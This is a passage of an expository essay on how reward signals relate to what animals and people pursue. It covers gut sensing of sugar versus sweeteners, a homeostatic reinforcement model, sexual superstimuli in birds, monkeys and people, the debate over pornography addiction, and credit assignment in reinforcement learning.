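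Neuropod cells respond to sweeteners as well as to sugar. Both produced activity in the vagus nerve within seconds of entering the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine. But the cells released glutamate in response to sugar and ATP in response to sucralose. Of 54 vagal neurons that the researchers examined, 41 per cent responded only to sucrose and 22 per cent only to sucralose.

To test whether these signals affected choice, the researchers bred mice whose neuropod cells stopped working under green light. They implanted a flexible optical fibre in each mouse's duodenum to deliver the light. Every mouse first drank sucrose and sucralose until it had a stable preference for sucrose. It then had an hour to choose between them while the light went on for one minute in every three.

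With the green light on, sucrose made up 90.8 per cent of what ordinary mice drank and 58.9 per cent of what the eight mice with light-sensitive cells drank. The light changed how those eight mice divided their drinking between the bottles, but not how much they drank in total. Their usual preference returned in a later test without the light.

Tan and colleagues' mice needed a day or two to develop a preference, which suggests they were learning from what happened after they drank. Buchanan and colleagues' mice had already learned, and could presumably have relied on any difference in taste between the drinks, but they still lost most of their preference within an hour when the gut signal was missing. An experienced mouse therefore seems to use the signal while it is drinking, as well as to learn from it afterwards.

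In another experiment, blocking glutamate receptors in the duodenum reduced the preference for sucrose from 82.4 to 44.0 per cent. Only four mice were tested, but the result agrees with the light experiment. Activating the neuropod cells in four other mice made them drink more sucralose. *Immediate glucose signaling transmitted via the vagus nerve in gut–brain neural communication* (Yamada, Natsubori and colleagues, 2025) traced the pathway further into the brain, finding that glucose in the intestine rapidly activates the frontal cortex through the vagus nerve and dopamine.

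### Glucose that the body cannot burn

De Araujo and colleagues attributed their mice's preference to calories, but sugar, unlike sweeteners, also delivers glucose to SGLT1, a protein in the gut wall that carries glucose into cells. The preference might depend on the energy or only on the transporter.

SGLT1 transports a compound called MDG as it does glucose, but the body cannot break MDG down for energy. When Tan and colleagues gave five mice a choice between MDG and acesulfame K, the mice came to strongly prefer MDG. MDG also activated most of the vagal neurons that responded to glucose.

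Conversely, fructose contains calories, but SGLT1 does not transport it. Fewer than 10 per cent of the glucose-responsive vagal neurons reacted to it, and it did not create a preference.

| Substance | Does SGLT1 transport it? | Can the body burn it? | Result in Tan and colleagues' mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose | Yes | Yes | Strong preference over sweetener |
| MDG | Yes | No | Strong preference over sweetener |
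| Fructose | No | Yes | No preference created |
| Acesulfame K | No | No | Attractive at first, then lost to glucose |

In this table, preference follows the transporter rather than the energy. Tan and colleagues concluded that the system recognises the sugar molecule itself. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* supports a specific role for SGLT1. In mice without it, no vagal neurons responded to sugar in the gut, but responses to fat were unaffected. The gut therefore seems to have separate detectors for particular nutrients rather than a single meter for calories.

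*Sugar Metabolism Regulates Flavor Preferences and Portal Glucose Sensing* argues that the transporter cannot be the whole explanation. Mice much preferred flavours paired with stomach infusions of glucose to flavours paired with infusions of MDG, even when surgery had made food bypass the duodenum. Infusing glucose into the portal vein, which carries blood from the gut to the liver, raised dopamine in the brain's reward circuits, but infusing MDG did not.

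These results are compatible with Tan and colleagues' data, because Tan's group compared MDG with acesulfame K, while these experiments compared it with glucose. MDG could easily be more rewarding than acesulfame K and less rewarding than glucose. That would happen if the transporter supplied one signal and glucose metabolism supplied another. The evidence does conflict with the stronger claim that metabolism makes no difference.

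### Is a deeper sensor still a cue?

The transporter SGLT1 responds to a molecule's shape, and MDG has the right shape but provides no energy. In that sense SGLT1 detects a cue, just as the tongue does. A mouse that prefers MDG is making the same kind of mistake as a rat that works for saccharin.

The tongue's sweet receptor is easier to fool than the gut's glucose transporter, SGLT1. Saccharin, acesulfame K and sucralose have quite different structures, but all taste sweet, and none can substitute for glucose at SGLT1. The sugars that SGLT1 normally encounters, glucose and galactose, are both usable, so an animal that relied on the transporter would rarely have wasted effort on something it couldn't digest. Staddon's point about giant eggs, that selection cannot correct a mistake animals never have the chance to make, applies here too.

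A sensor that responds to glucose being burned would be even harder to fool, because any substance that cells can burn provides energy. Researchers could still bypass the sensor, as Tan and colleagues did by activating neurons in the brainstem with a drug.

The tongue and the gut both respond to cues, but the gut's later signals require something much closer to food. Many substances taste sweet to a rat without feeding it, so we should not conclude that its drive for food is really a drive for sweetness.

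### Reward as an estimate of reduced need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, revived Hull's theory in a form that allows for saccharin. They describe an animal's internal state, H, as a list of quantities that its body tries to keep near preferred levels, such as blood glucose and temperature. The drive, D(H), measures how far the state is from those levels:

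D(H) = (Σ |h*ᵢ − hᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

where

- hᵢ is the present level of quantity i, and h*ᵢ is its preferred level;
- n and m are numbers that set how steeply the drive rises as the state moves away from the preferred levels.

If eating something changes the state by K, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

An animal that maximises this reward also keeps itself healthy. Suppose that it discounts later rewards by a factor γ, and that its state goes from H₀ to H₁, H₂ and so on. Most of the terms in its total reward combine, leaving

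Σ γᵗ[D(Hₜ) − D(Hₜ₊₁)] = D(H₀) − (1 − γ) Σ γᵗD(Hₜ₊₁)

The animal cannot change its starting drive, D(H₀), so it can increase its total reward only by keeping its later drives low, which means staying close to its preferred levels. Keramati and Gutkin prove the corresponding result for continuous time.

Digestion is slow, however, and dopamine neurons respond to unexpected food immediately. Keramati and Gutkin therefore propose that the brain estimates the effect of food from its taste and other sensory properties. Writing this estimate as K̂, the reward becomes

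r = D(H) − D(H + K̂)

The body still changes by the true amount, K. In an older experiment that they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount delivered to the stomach. When animals received water by both routes, they stopped pecking once the total reached a certain amount. So water in the stomach reduced the need for water but did not act as a reward, as the equation predicts if the animals could not sense it arriving.

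A simple case shows what the model predicts for saccharin. If energy is the only quantity, n = 4 and m = 2, then the drive is the square of the shortfall, so a rat that is 10 units short of energy has a drive of 100. If a drink of sugar solution supplies 2 units, and anything equally sweet produces an estimate of 2 units, the first drink of sugar solution reduces the shortfall from 10 to 8 and its reward is 100 − 64 = 36. An equally sweet drink of saccharin produces the same reward but leaves the rat 10 units short.

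| Drink | Shortfall before a sugary drink | Reward from sugar | Shortfall before a saccharin drink | Reward from saccharin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 36 | 10 | 36 |
| 2 | 8 | 28 | 10 | 36 |
| 3 | 6 | 20 | 10 | 36 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 10 | 36 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 36 |
| 6 | 0 | −4 | 10 | 36 |

After five drinks, the rat with sugar has received 100 units of reward and is no longer hungry, while the rat with saccharin has received 180 units and is as hungry as it was at the start. The earlier proof does not apply to the saccharin rat, because it requires the rat's expected drive after a drink to match its actual drive on average. Keramati and Gutkin note that their result holds only if this estimate is unbiased.

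In 1967 Elliot Valenstein reported that rats preferred a 3 per cent glucose solution to saccharin when well fed, but preferred saccharin during 30 days of restricted food, which put them at risk of avoidable starvation. The result does not always replicate. The rats also kept drinking some glucose, which may have maintained their association between sweetness and calories.

Normally, the estimate should improve with experience. Keramati and Gutkin allow for this without committing themselves to a formula, but a simple rule would move K̂ a fifth of the way towards the true value after each drink:

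K̂ ← K̂ + 0.2(K − K̂)

For saccharin K is 0, so each revision lowers the estimate, from 2 to 1.6, then to 1.28. If the rat is 10 units short each time, the reward falls from 36 to 29.4, then to 24.0, and is about 4.2 after ten revisions. A sugar solution that the rat can tell apart from saccharin still gives a reward of 36. This fits what Tan and colleagues' mice did. They treated the two drinks alike at first and later switched to glucose.

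The mice's response to MDG shows why the rule shouldn't use the true K. MDG provides no energy, so the estimate for it should fall as it does for saccharin, but the mice came to prefer it. The brain must instead correct its quick, unreliable estimate with a slower one, based on a later signal such as activity at SGLT1, that is fairly reliable but can also be wrong.

Two other results are hard to reconcile with the model. If the estimate K̂ depended only on taste, sweet-blind mice should get little or no reward from sucrose, yet they learned to prefer it and it raised their dopamine. K̂ therefore has to include signals from the gut. Sheffield and Roby's rats kept responding for saccharin, even though under the model repeated experience should have reduced its value.

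The model also doesn't easily explain why an animal that isn't hungry would drink sweetener. For a rat with no shortfall, a drink that seems to supply 2 units should have a reward of −4, but Tan and colleagues' mice drank acesulfame K even though food was always available. The mice may have been slightly hungry between meals, or sweetness may be rewarding independently of any estimate of need.

Keramati and Gutkin consider this possibility when they discuss overeating, and add a positive term, T, to the reward for very palatable foods. In their simulations, an agent with such food keeps eating after its need is gone and settles above its preferred level. Saccharin could work through T, an excessive K̂, or both. Varying hunger would help distinguish them, because fullness changes the reward from K̂ but not T. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent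 Dopamine Responding* applies the model to a similar case, the changing appeal of salt.

Revising the estimate may also harm the animal. Swithers and Davidson gave some rats food in which sweetness reliably signalled extra calories and gave others saccharin, which broke the connection. The rats that ate saccharin took in more calories and gained more weight, and their bodies responded less strongly to sweet food. A rat that learns that sweetness predicts little energy may be poorly prepared for sweet food that does contain energy.

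### Evidence from people

Most of the detailed evidence comes from mice. Charles Zuker, who led the work by Tan and colleagues, believes that people have essentially the same glucose-sensing pathway, according to HHMI, which funds his laboratory. Buchanan and colleagues found that human intestinal tissue grown in a dish released glutamate in response to sucrose but not sucralose, though all the tissue came from one donor. *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, a review, cautions that the rodent findings do not establish that the same mechanisms determine what children choose to eat.

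Brain imaging suggests that people register the difference between sugar and sweetener. In *BMI Modulates Calorie-Dependent Dopamine Changes in Accumbens from Glucose Intake*, volunteers liked the sweetness of a glucose drink and a sucralose drink almost equally, rating them 4.7 and 4.8. But in leaner people, glucose raised dopamine more than sucralose did, while in heavier people, dopamine tended to be lower after glucose than after sucralose.

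Kathleen Page's group at the University of Southern California published a larger trial in 2025. On separate days, 75 young adults drank water, a sucralose solution or an equally sweet sucrose solution. They were hungrier after sucralose than after sucrose, and blood flow was higher in the hypothalamus, which helps control appetite. Compared with water, sucralose also increased this blood flow, but it did not increase hunger. The difference in hunger therefore seems to arise mainly because sugar reduces hunger, not because sucralose increases it. The trial measured responses to single drinks, so it cannot show whether people would gradually lose interest in sucralose.

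In 2013 Ivan de Araujo, Dana Small and colleagues studied how people learn about flavours by giving them one flavoured drink with 112.5 calories of a carbohydrate they could not detect and another with none. People came to like the first flavour slightly more. When they later tasted it without the calories in a brain scanner, the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, responded more strongly in those whose blood glucose had risen more after the original drink. This response was unrelated to how much they liked the flavour. So in people, as in mice, the use of glucose seems to affect what a flavour comes to predict, and can do so without a matching change in enjoyment.

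In 2017, Maria Veldhuizen, Small and colleagues reported that some lower-calorie drinks trained a stronger brain response and greater liking than drinks with more calories. They varied the drinks' sweetness with sucralose and their calories with the same tasteless carbohydrate. The metabolic response was larger when the sweetness was in proportion to the calories. In people, sweetness may therefore affect how the body handles the energy that follows, so the signals from the tongue and the gut are not simply additive.

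The most relevant evidence on whether a sweetened drink loses its appeal comes from a trial in the Netherlands. Janne de Ruyter and colleagues gave 203 children either a sugary drink or a similar-tasting sugar-free one every day for 18 months, without telling them which it was. About seven in ten completed the trial. Children given the sugary drink liked and wanted their drink somewhat more than the other children did (odds ratios of about 1.6), but the two drinks were about equally filling.

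This effect is much weaker than the near-complete switch in mice, but differences between the experiments could explain why. The mice could compare two bottles side by side and drink as much as they wanted, whereas each child had one small drink a day as part of an ordinary diet. Nobody has shown whether children given free access to both drinks would behave like the mice.

Researchers have to hide the drink's contents from participants in experiments of this kind, because expectations alone can alter how the brain's reward system responds to sweetness. Mainetto, Westwater and colleagues found this effect in people, who, unlike mice, have beliefs about sweeteners. Someone who reads "sugar-free" on a label may enjoy the drink less, or more because they are trying to lose weight.

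### Why sweeteners still sell

Diet drinks may have lasted, even though post-ingestive signals favour sugar, because sweeteners still taste good. According to *Long-Term Consumption of Sucralose Induces Hepatic Insulin Resistance*, more than 40 per cent of American adults and over a quarter of children consumed low-calorie sweeteners in a survey from 2009 to 2012. The mouse experiments show that mice prefer sugar to sweetener, but they don't show that sweetener becomes unpleasant. Tan and colleagues' mice still chose acesulfame K over water when their brainstem neurons could not respond to sugar.

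Many buyers also want a drink without sugar. Sweeteners became popular among people with diabetes and people trying to control their weight, who buy the product because it lacks the calories, even if they find cola with sugar more rewarding.

Sweeteners may also stay rewarding because of how people consume them. Someone who drinks diet cola with a sandwich is much like Holman's rats, which learned to prefer a saccharin drink because food reached their stomachs soon afterwards. The brain may credit the sandwich's calories to the drink's flavour. Caffeine could have a similar effect. If so, diet drinks should lose more of their appeal for people who always have them without food or caffeine than for people who have them with meals.

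Tan and colleagues argue that sweeteners have done little to reduce people's sugar consumption because they don't activate the pathway from the gut to the brain. They suggest that chemists could develop sweeteners that activate both this pathway and the sweet receptors on the tongue. MDG triggers the pathway in mice without providing usable calories, although the mice still find glucose considerably more rewarding.

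## Sexual images: reward without a partner

A sexual photograph shows what a partner might look like and supplies nothing else, so pornography is a split test in the same sense as diet cola. It is stricter in one respect, because viewers know that no partner is present, whereas someone can mistake diet cola for sugared cola.

Knowing that an image is only a picture does not cancel arousal. If the drive responded only to what people believed about their situation, this knowledge would end the response. At least part of the response must therefore depend on appearance, and a considered belief can't switch that part off. Similarly, two lines in an optical illusion can still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal.

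Beliefs still make some difference. In two online studies that Marini and colleagues published in 2024, people who rated pictures of models in underwear reported more arousal at those they took for real photographs than at those they took to be computer-generated. The ratings were self-reports, and the studies looked at whether people believed the model existed, not whether they believed the model was present.

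Appearance isn't necessary either, because erotic fiction arouses people with words alone. An innate visual detector cannot respond to a printed sentence, so learned meanings must also be able to trigger arousal, perhaps by the indirect route that Byrnes proposes. Pictures show that a visual cue can cause arousal without a belief that a partner is there, but they don't show that the drive is for visual cues.

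### A head on a stick

In the early 1960s Martin Schein and Edward Hale tested how much of a hen a male turkey needed to see to respond sexually. According to Atlas Obscura's *How to Seduce a Turkey*, they removed the feet, the wings and eventually the rest of the body from a stuffed hen, leaving only a head and neck on a stick. Males courted the head and then made mounting movements just behind it, where the body would have been. They also courted a headless body, but rarely mounted it.

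Schein and Hale concluded that cocks, by contrast, need both the head and the body, as Otis (1968) reports in *Stimulus Determinants of Sexual Behavior in the Male Japanese Quail*. Otis also cites several experiments in which male turkeys, ducks and chickens that had known only their human keepers later courted people in preference to females of their own species. Early experience can therefore change which cues a bird responds to.

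The turkey experiments show that a head is enough to trigger mating behaviour, but not that males prefer it to a live hen. Long-tailed widowbirds are a better example of a sexual superstimulus. In *Visual Control of Sexual Behavior*, Akins and Burns describe an experiment in which Malte Andersson altered the length of males' tails and found that females preferred males with tails 25 centimetres longer than natural. But the tails were on real males, so the experiment did not separate the effect of the tail from the effect of the partner.

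### Quail and a cloth object

Michael Domjan's group at the University of Texas tried to train male Japanese quail to mate with an object. They first used a bright yellow toy dog, which they showed to each male for 30 seconds before letting in a female. The males learned to approach the toy but never tried to copulate with it.

Domjan, Huber-McDonald and Holloway (1992), in *Conditioning copulatory behavior to an artificial object*, got more male quail to copulate with a cloth object by first making it look like a female. They mounted a female's stuffed head and neck in front of a terrycloth pad and gradually covered the neck and then the head with cloth. In the final test, only a cloth cylinder and pad were visible. Eight of the 17 males trained this way copulated with the object, compared with three of the 17 that had seen only the cloth version.

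In one experiment, four out of ten males copulated with the cloth object even though they met a female a day after seeing it, the same number as in a group that met her immediately afterwards. The object therefore did not have to signal that a female was coming. In another, 13 males trained with an uncovered head and then faced the cloth version without any intermediate steps, and only one copulated with it. The groups were small, but the results suggest that an innate response to a female's head started the behaviour and that learning then extended it, in small steps, to an object with no quail features.

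A learned response normally fades once the reward stops, a process called extinction. In *An animal model of fetishism*, Köksal, Domjan and colleagues (2004) stopped presenting a female after the cloth object. Male quail that had only approached the object lost interest, but those that had copulated with it kept responding to it. Responding did not persist in this way when the signal was a light, which a quail cannot mount, or when the reward was food.

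Köksal, Kumru and Domjan (2017), in *Resistance to Extinction and Psychopathology*, tested whether the cloth had itself become a reward. They paired it with a female 30 times, then stopped supplying females and paired a flashing light with the cloth. The 20 males that copulated with the cloth learned to approach the light, while the 19 that only approached the cloth learned very little. Köksal and colleagues compare this with Sheffield and Roby's rats, which kept working for saccharin. In both cases, the act of drinking or copulating seems to provide some reward even without its usual result.

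The males' own behavior determined which of these two groups they were in, however, so those that copulated may have had a stronger sexual drive to begin with. Deprivation also affects copulation with the cloth, which sometimes increases after the females stop coming. Köksal, Kumru and colleagues (2021) investigated this increase in 57 new males and found it only in those without access to a female in their home cages. Males with access kept copulating with the cloth at about the same rate.

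Persistence did not reduce these males' reproductive success in the one experiment that measured it. *Sexual Fetishism in a Quail (Coturnix japonica) Model System* reports that males that copulated with the cloth were slower and less efficient when they mated with a real female, yet fertilised a larger proportion of her eggs than other males did. The researchers had not expected the higher fertilisation rate.

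### Monkeys that pay to look

Quail can mount a cloth object, but a picture can only be looked at. In *Monkeys Pay Per View*, Deaner, Khera and Platt (2005) measured how much male rhesus macaques value seeing pictures. A thirsty monkey chose between two targets by looking at one of them. Both delivered fruit juice, and one also displayed a picture for a little over half a second. The researchers varied the amounts of juice until the monkey chose each target equally often, much as Baerends and Drent had enlarged a plain egg until a gull's choice changed.

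The monkeys accepted less juice to see the hindquarters of females or the faces of high-status monkeys, and required extra juice to look at low-status faces. The difference in juice between the preferred pictures and the low-status faces was about 10 per cent of the amount on offer. All four monkeys tested showed the same pattern. Brightness, contrast, size and redness did not predict their choices.

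Choosing a target on a screen is not part of a macaque's mating behaviour, so this is evidence that the pictures were rewarding and did not merely release an innate response. It is less clear that the reward was sexual. Deaner and colleagues argue that the monkeys gave up juice for social information, since a male in the wild benefits from knowing which females are fertile and which rivals are dangerous. The monkeys also gave up juice to see high-status faces, most of them male, but they did not value female faces in general more than male ones. For an animal that wants information, a picture may be a fairly good substitute for seeing the real animal.

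### Is the picture a reward or a promise of one?

People will also work to see sexual pictures, but most adults have learned what such pictures can lead to. Neuroscientists therefore disagree about whether a sexual image is itself a reward or a learned signal that a reward is coming. They call such a signal a cue, but "predictor" is clearer because what ethologists call a cue doesn't have to be learned.

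In *Visual Sexual Stimuli—Cue or Reward?* (2016), Gola, Wordecha and colleagues surveyed 40 brain studies that used sexual images. Nine studies treated the images as predictors of reward and 16 treated them as rewards, with one study counted in both groups. The rest did not specify. Gola and colleagues argue that the images' role depends on the setting. At home, pornography usually leads to masturbation and orgasm, so it predicts a reward, but participants in a scanner expect nothing beyond the pictures, so the pictures must be the reward.

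They offer four kinds of evidence for the second claim:

- people say they enjoy the pictures;
- activity in the ventral striatum, part of the brain's reward system, rises with their ratings;
- people press a button about as quickly to see a sexual picture as to win money;
- abstract patterns that have preceded sexual pictures become attractive themselves.

An experiment in Rachman's *Sexual Fetishism* (1966) illustrates the last point. He repeatedly showed three men a slide of a pair of women's boots just before slides of nude women. The men took between 24 and 65 trials to respond sexually to the boots five times in a row. The response later faded when he showed the boots alone.

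None of this proves that the pictures are innately rewarding. People also enjoy money and work for it, though its value is entirely learned. Pictures that have often preceded orgasm could have become rewarding through learning too, just as the cloth object became able to train quail to approach a light. Researchers also can't be sure that participants expect nothing beyond the pictures. Gola and colleagues cite a 1976 study in which 24.5 per cent of men masturbated on the day they had seen sexual images in a laboratory, compared with 12.5 per cent on other days.

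The incentive delay task separates the brain's response to a sexual picture from its response to a symbol that predicts one. A participant first sees a symbol that indicates whether a sexual picture or money is at stake. He then has a second to press the correct button, and finally sees the picture or learns what he has won. Brain activity after the symbol reflects anticipation rather than a response to the picture. The task cannot show whether the picture's effect depends on a promise of orgasm. To test that, Gola and colleagues propose comparing sessions in which participants are allowed to climax with sessions in which they are not.

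### New pictures and familiar ones

Arousal declines when people see the same material repeatedly. Eric Koukounas and Ray Over demonstrated this around 2000 by showing men one erotic film clip many times in a session. The men's arousal fell steadily and recovered when the researchers switched to a new clip.

The men seem to have tired of that particular clip. If they had lost interest because no partner ever appeared, a new clip should not have revived their interest, since it contained no partner either. This differs from the correction that led Tan and colleagues' mice to abandon sweetener.

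Animals tire of real partners in a similar way. In many species, a male that has stopped mating with one female will start again when he meets another, which biologists call the Coolidge effect. Dennis Fiorino and colleagues found in 1997 that dopamine in the reward system of male rats rose when they met a female, fell back as they lost interest and rose again with a new one. A website can show a man a nearly unlimited series of new women, far more than an ancestral male would usually have met.

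People differ in how much novelty attracts them. In 2016, Paula Banca, Valerie Voon and colleagues compared 22 men with compulsive sexual behaviour with 40 other men. The first group more strongly preferred new sexual images to familiar ones, and brain scans showed that their response to repeated sexual images faded faster in one region, the dorsal cingulate. The comparison cannot show whether heavy use of pornography caused the preference for novelty or resulted from it.

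A signal after orgasm may also distinguish sex with a partner from masturbation to pictures. In 2006 Stuart Brody and Tillmann Krüger compared measurements of prolactin, a hormone that rises after orgasm and may contribute to satiety, and found that it rose much more after intercourse than after masturbation. The samples were small, and nobody has shown that people learn to prefer partners because of this difference, as mice learn to prefer sugar because of signals from the gut.

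### Do pictures replace partners?

If sexual images satisfied the whole drive, people who used them more should have less interest in partners. The evidence on whether they do is mixed and almost all observational.

Daily records test the idea most directly. In a study published in 2020, Marie-Pier Vaillancourt-Morel and colleagues asked 217 couples to report their sexual activity every day for 35 days. On days when women used pornography, the couple was more likely to have sex. On days when men used it, sex was less likely if their partner was a woman and more likely if their partner was a man. A simple theory of substitution would predict that sex would be less likely for everyone. Even the result for men with female partners could arise because they use pornography when their partner isn't interested in sex.

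Samuel Perry and Cyrus Schleifer used national survey data to follow married Americans over several years. They reported in 2018 that about 11 per cent of people who took up pornography had divorced by the next survey, compared with about 6 per cent of those who did not. But an unhappy marriage might lead to both pornography use and divorce. The researchers could adjust for the happiness that people reported at the start, but not for trouble that began between surveys.

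In a 2017 meta-analysis of 50 studies, Paul Wright and colleagues found that people who used more pornography were somewhat less satisfied with their relationships and sex lives. The average correlation was about −0.1, which would account for about 1 per cent of the variation in satisfaction. Perry later found that masturbation explained much of the link in two American surveys. Once he controlled for how often people masturbated, pornography use was either unrelated to relationship happiness or associated with slightly more of it.

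Broad trends are consistent with a larger effect. Peter Ueda and colleagues reported in 2020 that the proportion of American men aged 18 to 24 who had had no sex in the past year rose from 19 to 31 per cent between the early 2000s and 2016–18. Pornography became much easier to obtain during those years, but young people's work, living arrangements and social lives also changed, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the rise, if any, is due to pornography.

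### The dispute over addiction

Some people say they cannot control their use of pornography and seek treatment for it. Researchers disagree about whether this is an addiction, and their argument depends partly on whether a picture is a reward or a predictor of one.

According to Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge's incentive salience theory, addiction makes predictors of a reward trigger stronger wanting, while enjoyment of the reward itself stays the same or declines. If sexual images are predictors, addicted viewers' brains should therefore respond to them more strongly than other people's do, whereas if the images are rewards, the response should be the same or weaker.

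In 2015 Nicole Prause and colleagues found that people who reported problems with pornography had a weaker electrical brain response to sexual images than other people did, and took this as evidence against addiction. Gola argued that if the images were rewards, the result could equally be evidence for addiction. Unless researchers decide beforehand whether the images count as rewards, almost any result can support the addiction theory.

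The incentive delay task avoids this problem. Gola, Wordecha and colleagues used it in *Can Pornography be Addictive?* (2017) to compare 28 men seeking treatment with 24 other men. In the men seeking treatment, the ventral striatum responded more strongly to symbols that predicted sexual pictures, but not to symbols that predicted money. The two groups responded similarly to the pictures themselves. Incentive salience theory predicts this pattern, though the study was small and could not show whether the problem or the brain response came first. A similar experiment with 74 healthy men found no relation between such responses and signs of problematic use, perhaps because few of the men had serious problems.

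Critics point out that people's own moral views strongly affect whether they call themselves addicted. Joshua Grubbs and colleagues found in a 2019 meta-analysis that disapproving of one's own pornography use predicted self-reported problems much better than the amount of use did. In a randomised trial that David Fernandez and colleagues published in 2023, regular users who gave up pornography for a week showed no more withdrawal symptoms on average than those who kept using it.

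The World Health Organization's current classification of diseases recognises compulsive sexual behaviour disorder, but lists it with disorders of impulse control instead of addictions. Moral disapproval alone is not enough for a diagnosis. Wojciechowski (2024), in a dissertation on how people with the condition learn about rewards, describes many of its neural mechanisms as poorly understood. Some people do lose control of their use of sexual images, but that doesn't show that the images affect most viewers as a drug would.

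### Two readings of the sexual drive

Yudkowsky first used ice cream as his example. A critic pointed out that honey poured over animal fat, both of which our ancestors could get, contains more sugar and fat than ice cream does. An equal mixture is about 41 per cent sugar and 50 per cent fat, compared with roughly 20 and 10 per cent for ice cream. Yudkowsky conceded the point and suggested men scrolling through pornography on Tumblr as a replacement. Such pictures did not exist in the ancestral environment, and a constant supply of new ones exploits the Coolidge effect.

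The evidence supports a limited conclusion, that sexual images trigger reward without a partner and that new images revive a response that has faded. The LessWrong page *Evolutionary psychology* makes a similar point with a man who is attracted to a woman's complexion. Her make-up produces a look that once signalled fertility, and he doesn't mind, because he likes the way she looks. But he may still want a woman, and not just the look.

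The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2022), in *Human sexuality as test case for alignment*, is more impressed by how reliably the drive works. Nearly everyone comes to want sex, usually with a partner of the opposite sex, although the drive switches on only at puberty, after the brain has spent a decade learning in ways the genome could not control. Hormones trigger the change but spread too diffusely to wire up particular connections between neurons, so Millidge infers that the drive must be fairly simple. People also have to learn the relevant skills, which suggests that the genome specifies far less than the behaviour requires.

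In a longer version, *Human sexuality as an interesting case study of alignment*, Millidge adds that pornography has had surprisingly little apparent effect on sexual behaviour, given how unlike anything in the ancestral environment it is. He gives no data for this claim, and the studies of couples are broadly consistent with it but too weak to establish it. The rise in sexual inactivity among young men is a reason for caution.

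Millidge also argues that the drive develops mostly without reinforcement learning, since people want sex before they have had it. A commenter on the essay replied that a simple inborn reward might still produce complex desires through learning. Another pointed out that people encounter sex in fiction long before they experience it. Millidge accepted that culture shapes the concept that the innate reaction becomes attached to. The quail are a small-scale example, because their innate response to a female's head became attached to a piece of cloth through training.

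How reliable the sexual drive looks also depends on how success is defined. One commenter objected that sexual desire is only an imperfect proxy for passing on genes, as contraception makes obvious. Millidge concedes that the link between sex and children has largely broken. His case is much stronger if success means wanting a partner, since most people who look at pornography still want one. Astral Codex Ten's *What can fetish research tell us* suggests, half in jest, that fetishes may tell us something about the same problem. A fetish can be a failure even by the standard of wanting a partner, and it can develop without any modern invention.

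Both readings fit a drive that starts from a few simple cues and relies on learning for the rest. Millidge says such a drive takes little genetic information to specify. Its simplicity also makes it easy to trigger with a fake. The two readings differ over what will happen as the fakes improve. Millidge allows that fully realistic virtual sex might change people's behaviour, while one of his commenters would count even that as the drive reaching its target.

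Pornography may have displaced few partners because it is a poor imitation of one, with no touch, smell or response. The quail results suggest that such things matter. Once females stopped appearing, the quail lost interest in a light that had reliably signalled a female, but about half stayed interested in a cloth object they could mount.

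## From reward to motivation: what animals and people learn to pursue

Domjan's quail first responded to a female's head and eventually copulated with a cloth cylinder. Learning from reward is usually less dramatic but works in a similar way. An animal comes to value things that were present when the reward arrived, which may not include whatever triggered it. Knowing exactly what triggers an animal's reward therefore isn't enough to tell what the animal pursues.

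### Which thing gets the credit

Rewards arrive without labels. A learner that has just received one was probably seeing, hearing and thinking about many things, and has to work out which of them deserve the credit. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. In outline, the learning goes like this:

1. Something triggers the reward function, such as a sweetener reaching the tongue.
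2. The learner compares the reward with what it expected.
3. The difference raises or lowers the value of whatever the learner was representing at the time. Anything it was not representing keeps its old value.
4. When the learner later considers a plan, the plan brings some of those representations back to mind, and their values make the plan more or less attractive.

A variant of the temporal-difference rule makes the third step exact. Instead of storing one value for each situation, the learner keeps a weight for each feature it can represent, and adds up the weights of the features that are present. If no further reward follows, the rule is

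V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α(r − V)xᵢ

where

- xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent;
- wᵢ is the weight of feature i;
- r is the reward and α is the step size, as before.

Suppose someone only ever drinks diet cola with friends, each cola brings a reward of 1, and α = 0.1. The weights for "cola" and "friends" both start at 0. The first drink produces an error of 1, so each weight rises to 0.1. The second produces an error of 0.8, so each rises to 0.18. Both eventually approach 0.5. An evening with friends and no cola then has a value of 0.5, although in this example only a chemical on the tongue ever triggered reward.

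The result is different if the person has already drunk cola alone often enough for its weight to reach 1. Cola with friends then brings no surprise, so the error is 0 and the weight of "friends" stays at 0. Leon Kamin demonstrated this effect, called blocking, in the late 1960s. Rats that had learned to expect a shock after a noise learned very little about a light later added to the noise.

Animals also have inborn biases about which cues they associate with an outcome. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water from a spout that set off flashes and clicks when they licked it. Rats that became ill afterwards avoided the flavour, while rats that received shocks avoided the flashes and clicks.

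Varied experience tends to move credit towards the real trigger. If the person sometimes drinks cola alone and sometimes sees friends without it, the weight of "cola" rises to 1 and the weight of "friends" falls to 0. If they also try unsweetened cola and sweet lemonade, the credit shifts again, to sweetness. A learner with narrow experience can end up valuing things quite remote from the trigger.

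### The lever or the pellet

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food might want the food, or it might press only because pressing was rewarded before. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson distinguished these possibilities by making the food repulsive. They trained rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet and gave them another kind for free. Then they removed the lever and used lithium chloride to make each rat ill after it ate one of the two kinds. When they put the lever back, rats made ill after eating the lever's pellets pressed less than rats made ill after eating the free ones.

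The rats received no pellets during this final test, so they could not have learned from it that pressing now produced something nasty. They must have combined two facts they had learned separately, that the lever brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad. The simple value rule can't do this, because it would lower the value of pressing only after the rat pressed again and received a bad pellet.

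Rats may also have to discover that a food has become disgusting. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson reported in 1991 that rats who had been ill once after a session of pressing a lever for food kept pressing in a later test, unless they had tasted the food again in between. The illness had changed how they would react to the taste, but their plans apparently relied on the value they had already learned for the food, which stayed high until they tried it again.

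With enough practice, a rat may keep pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. Adams found in 1982 that pairing the food with illness reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses, but not in rats that had made 500. Later attempts to produce habits by extra training have had mixed results. If Adams was right, a well-practised rat may press without pursuing any goal.

Devaluation tests can show that a rat is pursuing the pellet, but not which of the pellet's properties it wants, because pairing the pellet with illness devalues both its taste and its nourishment.

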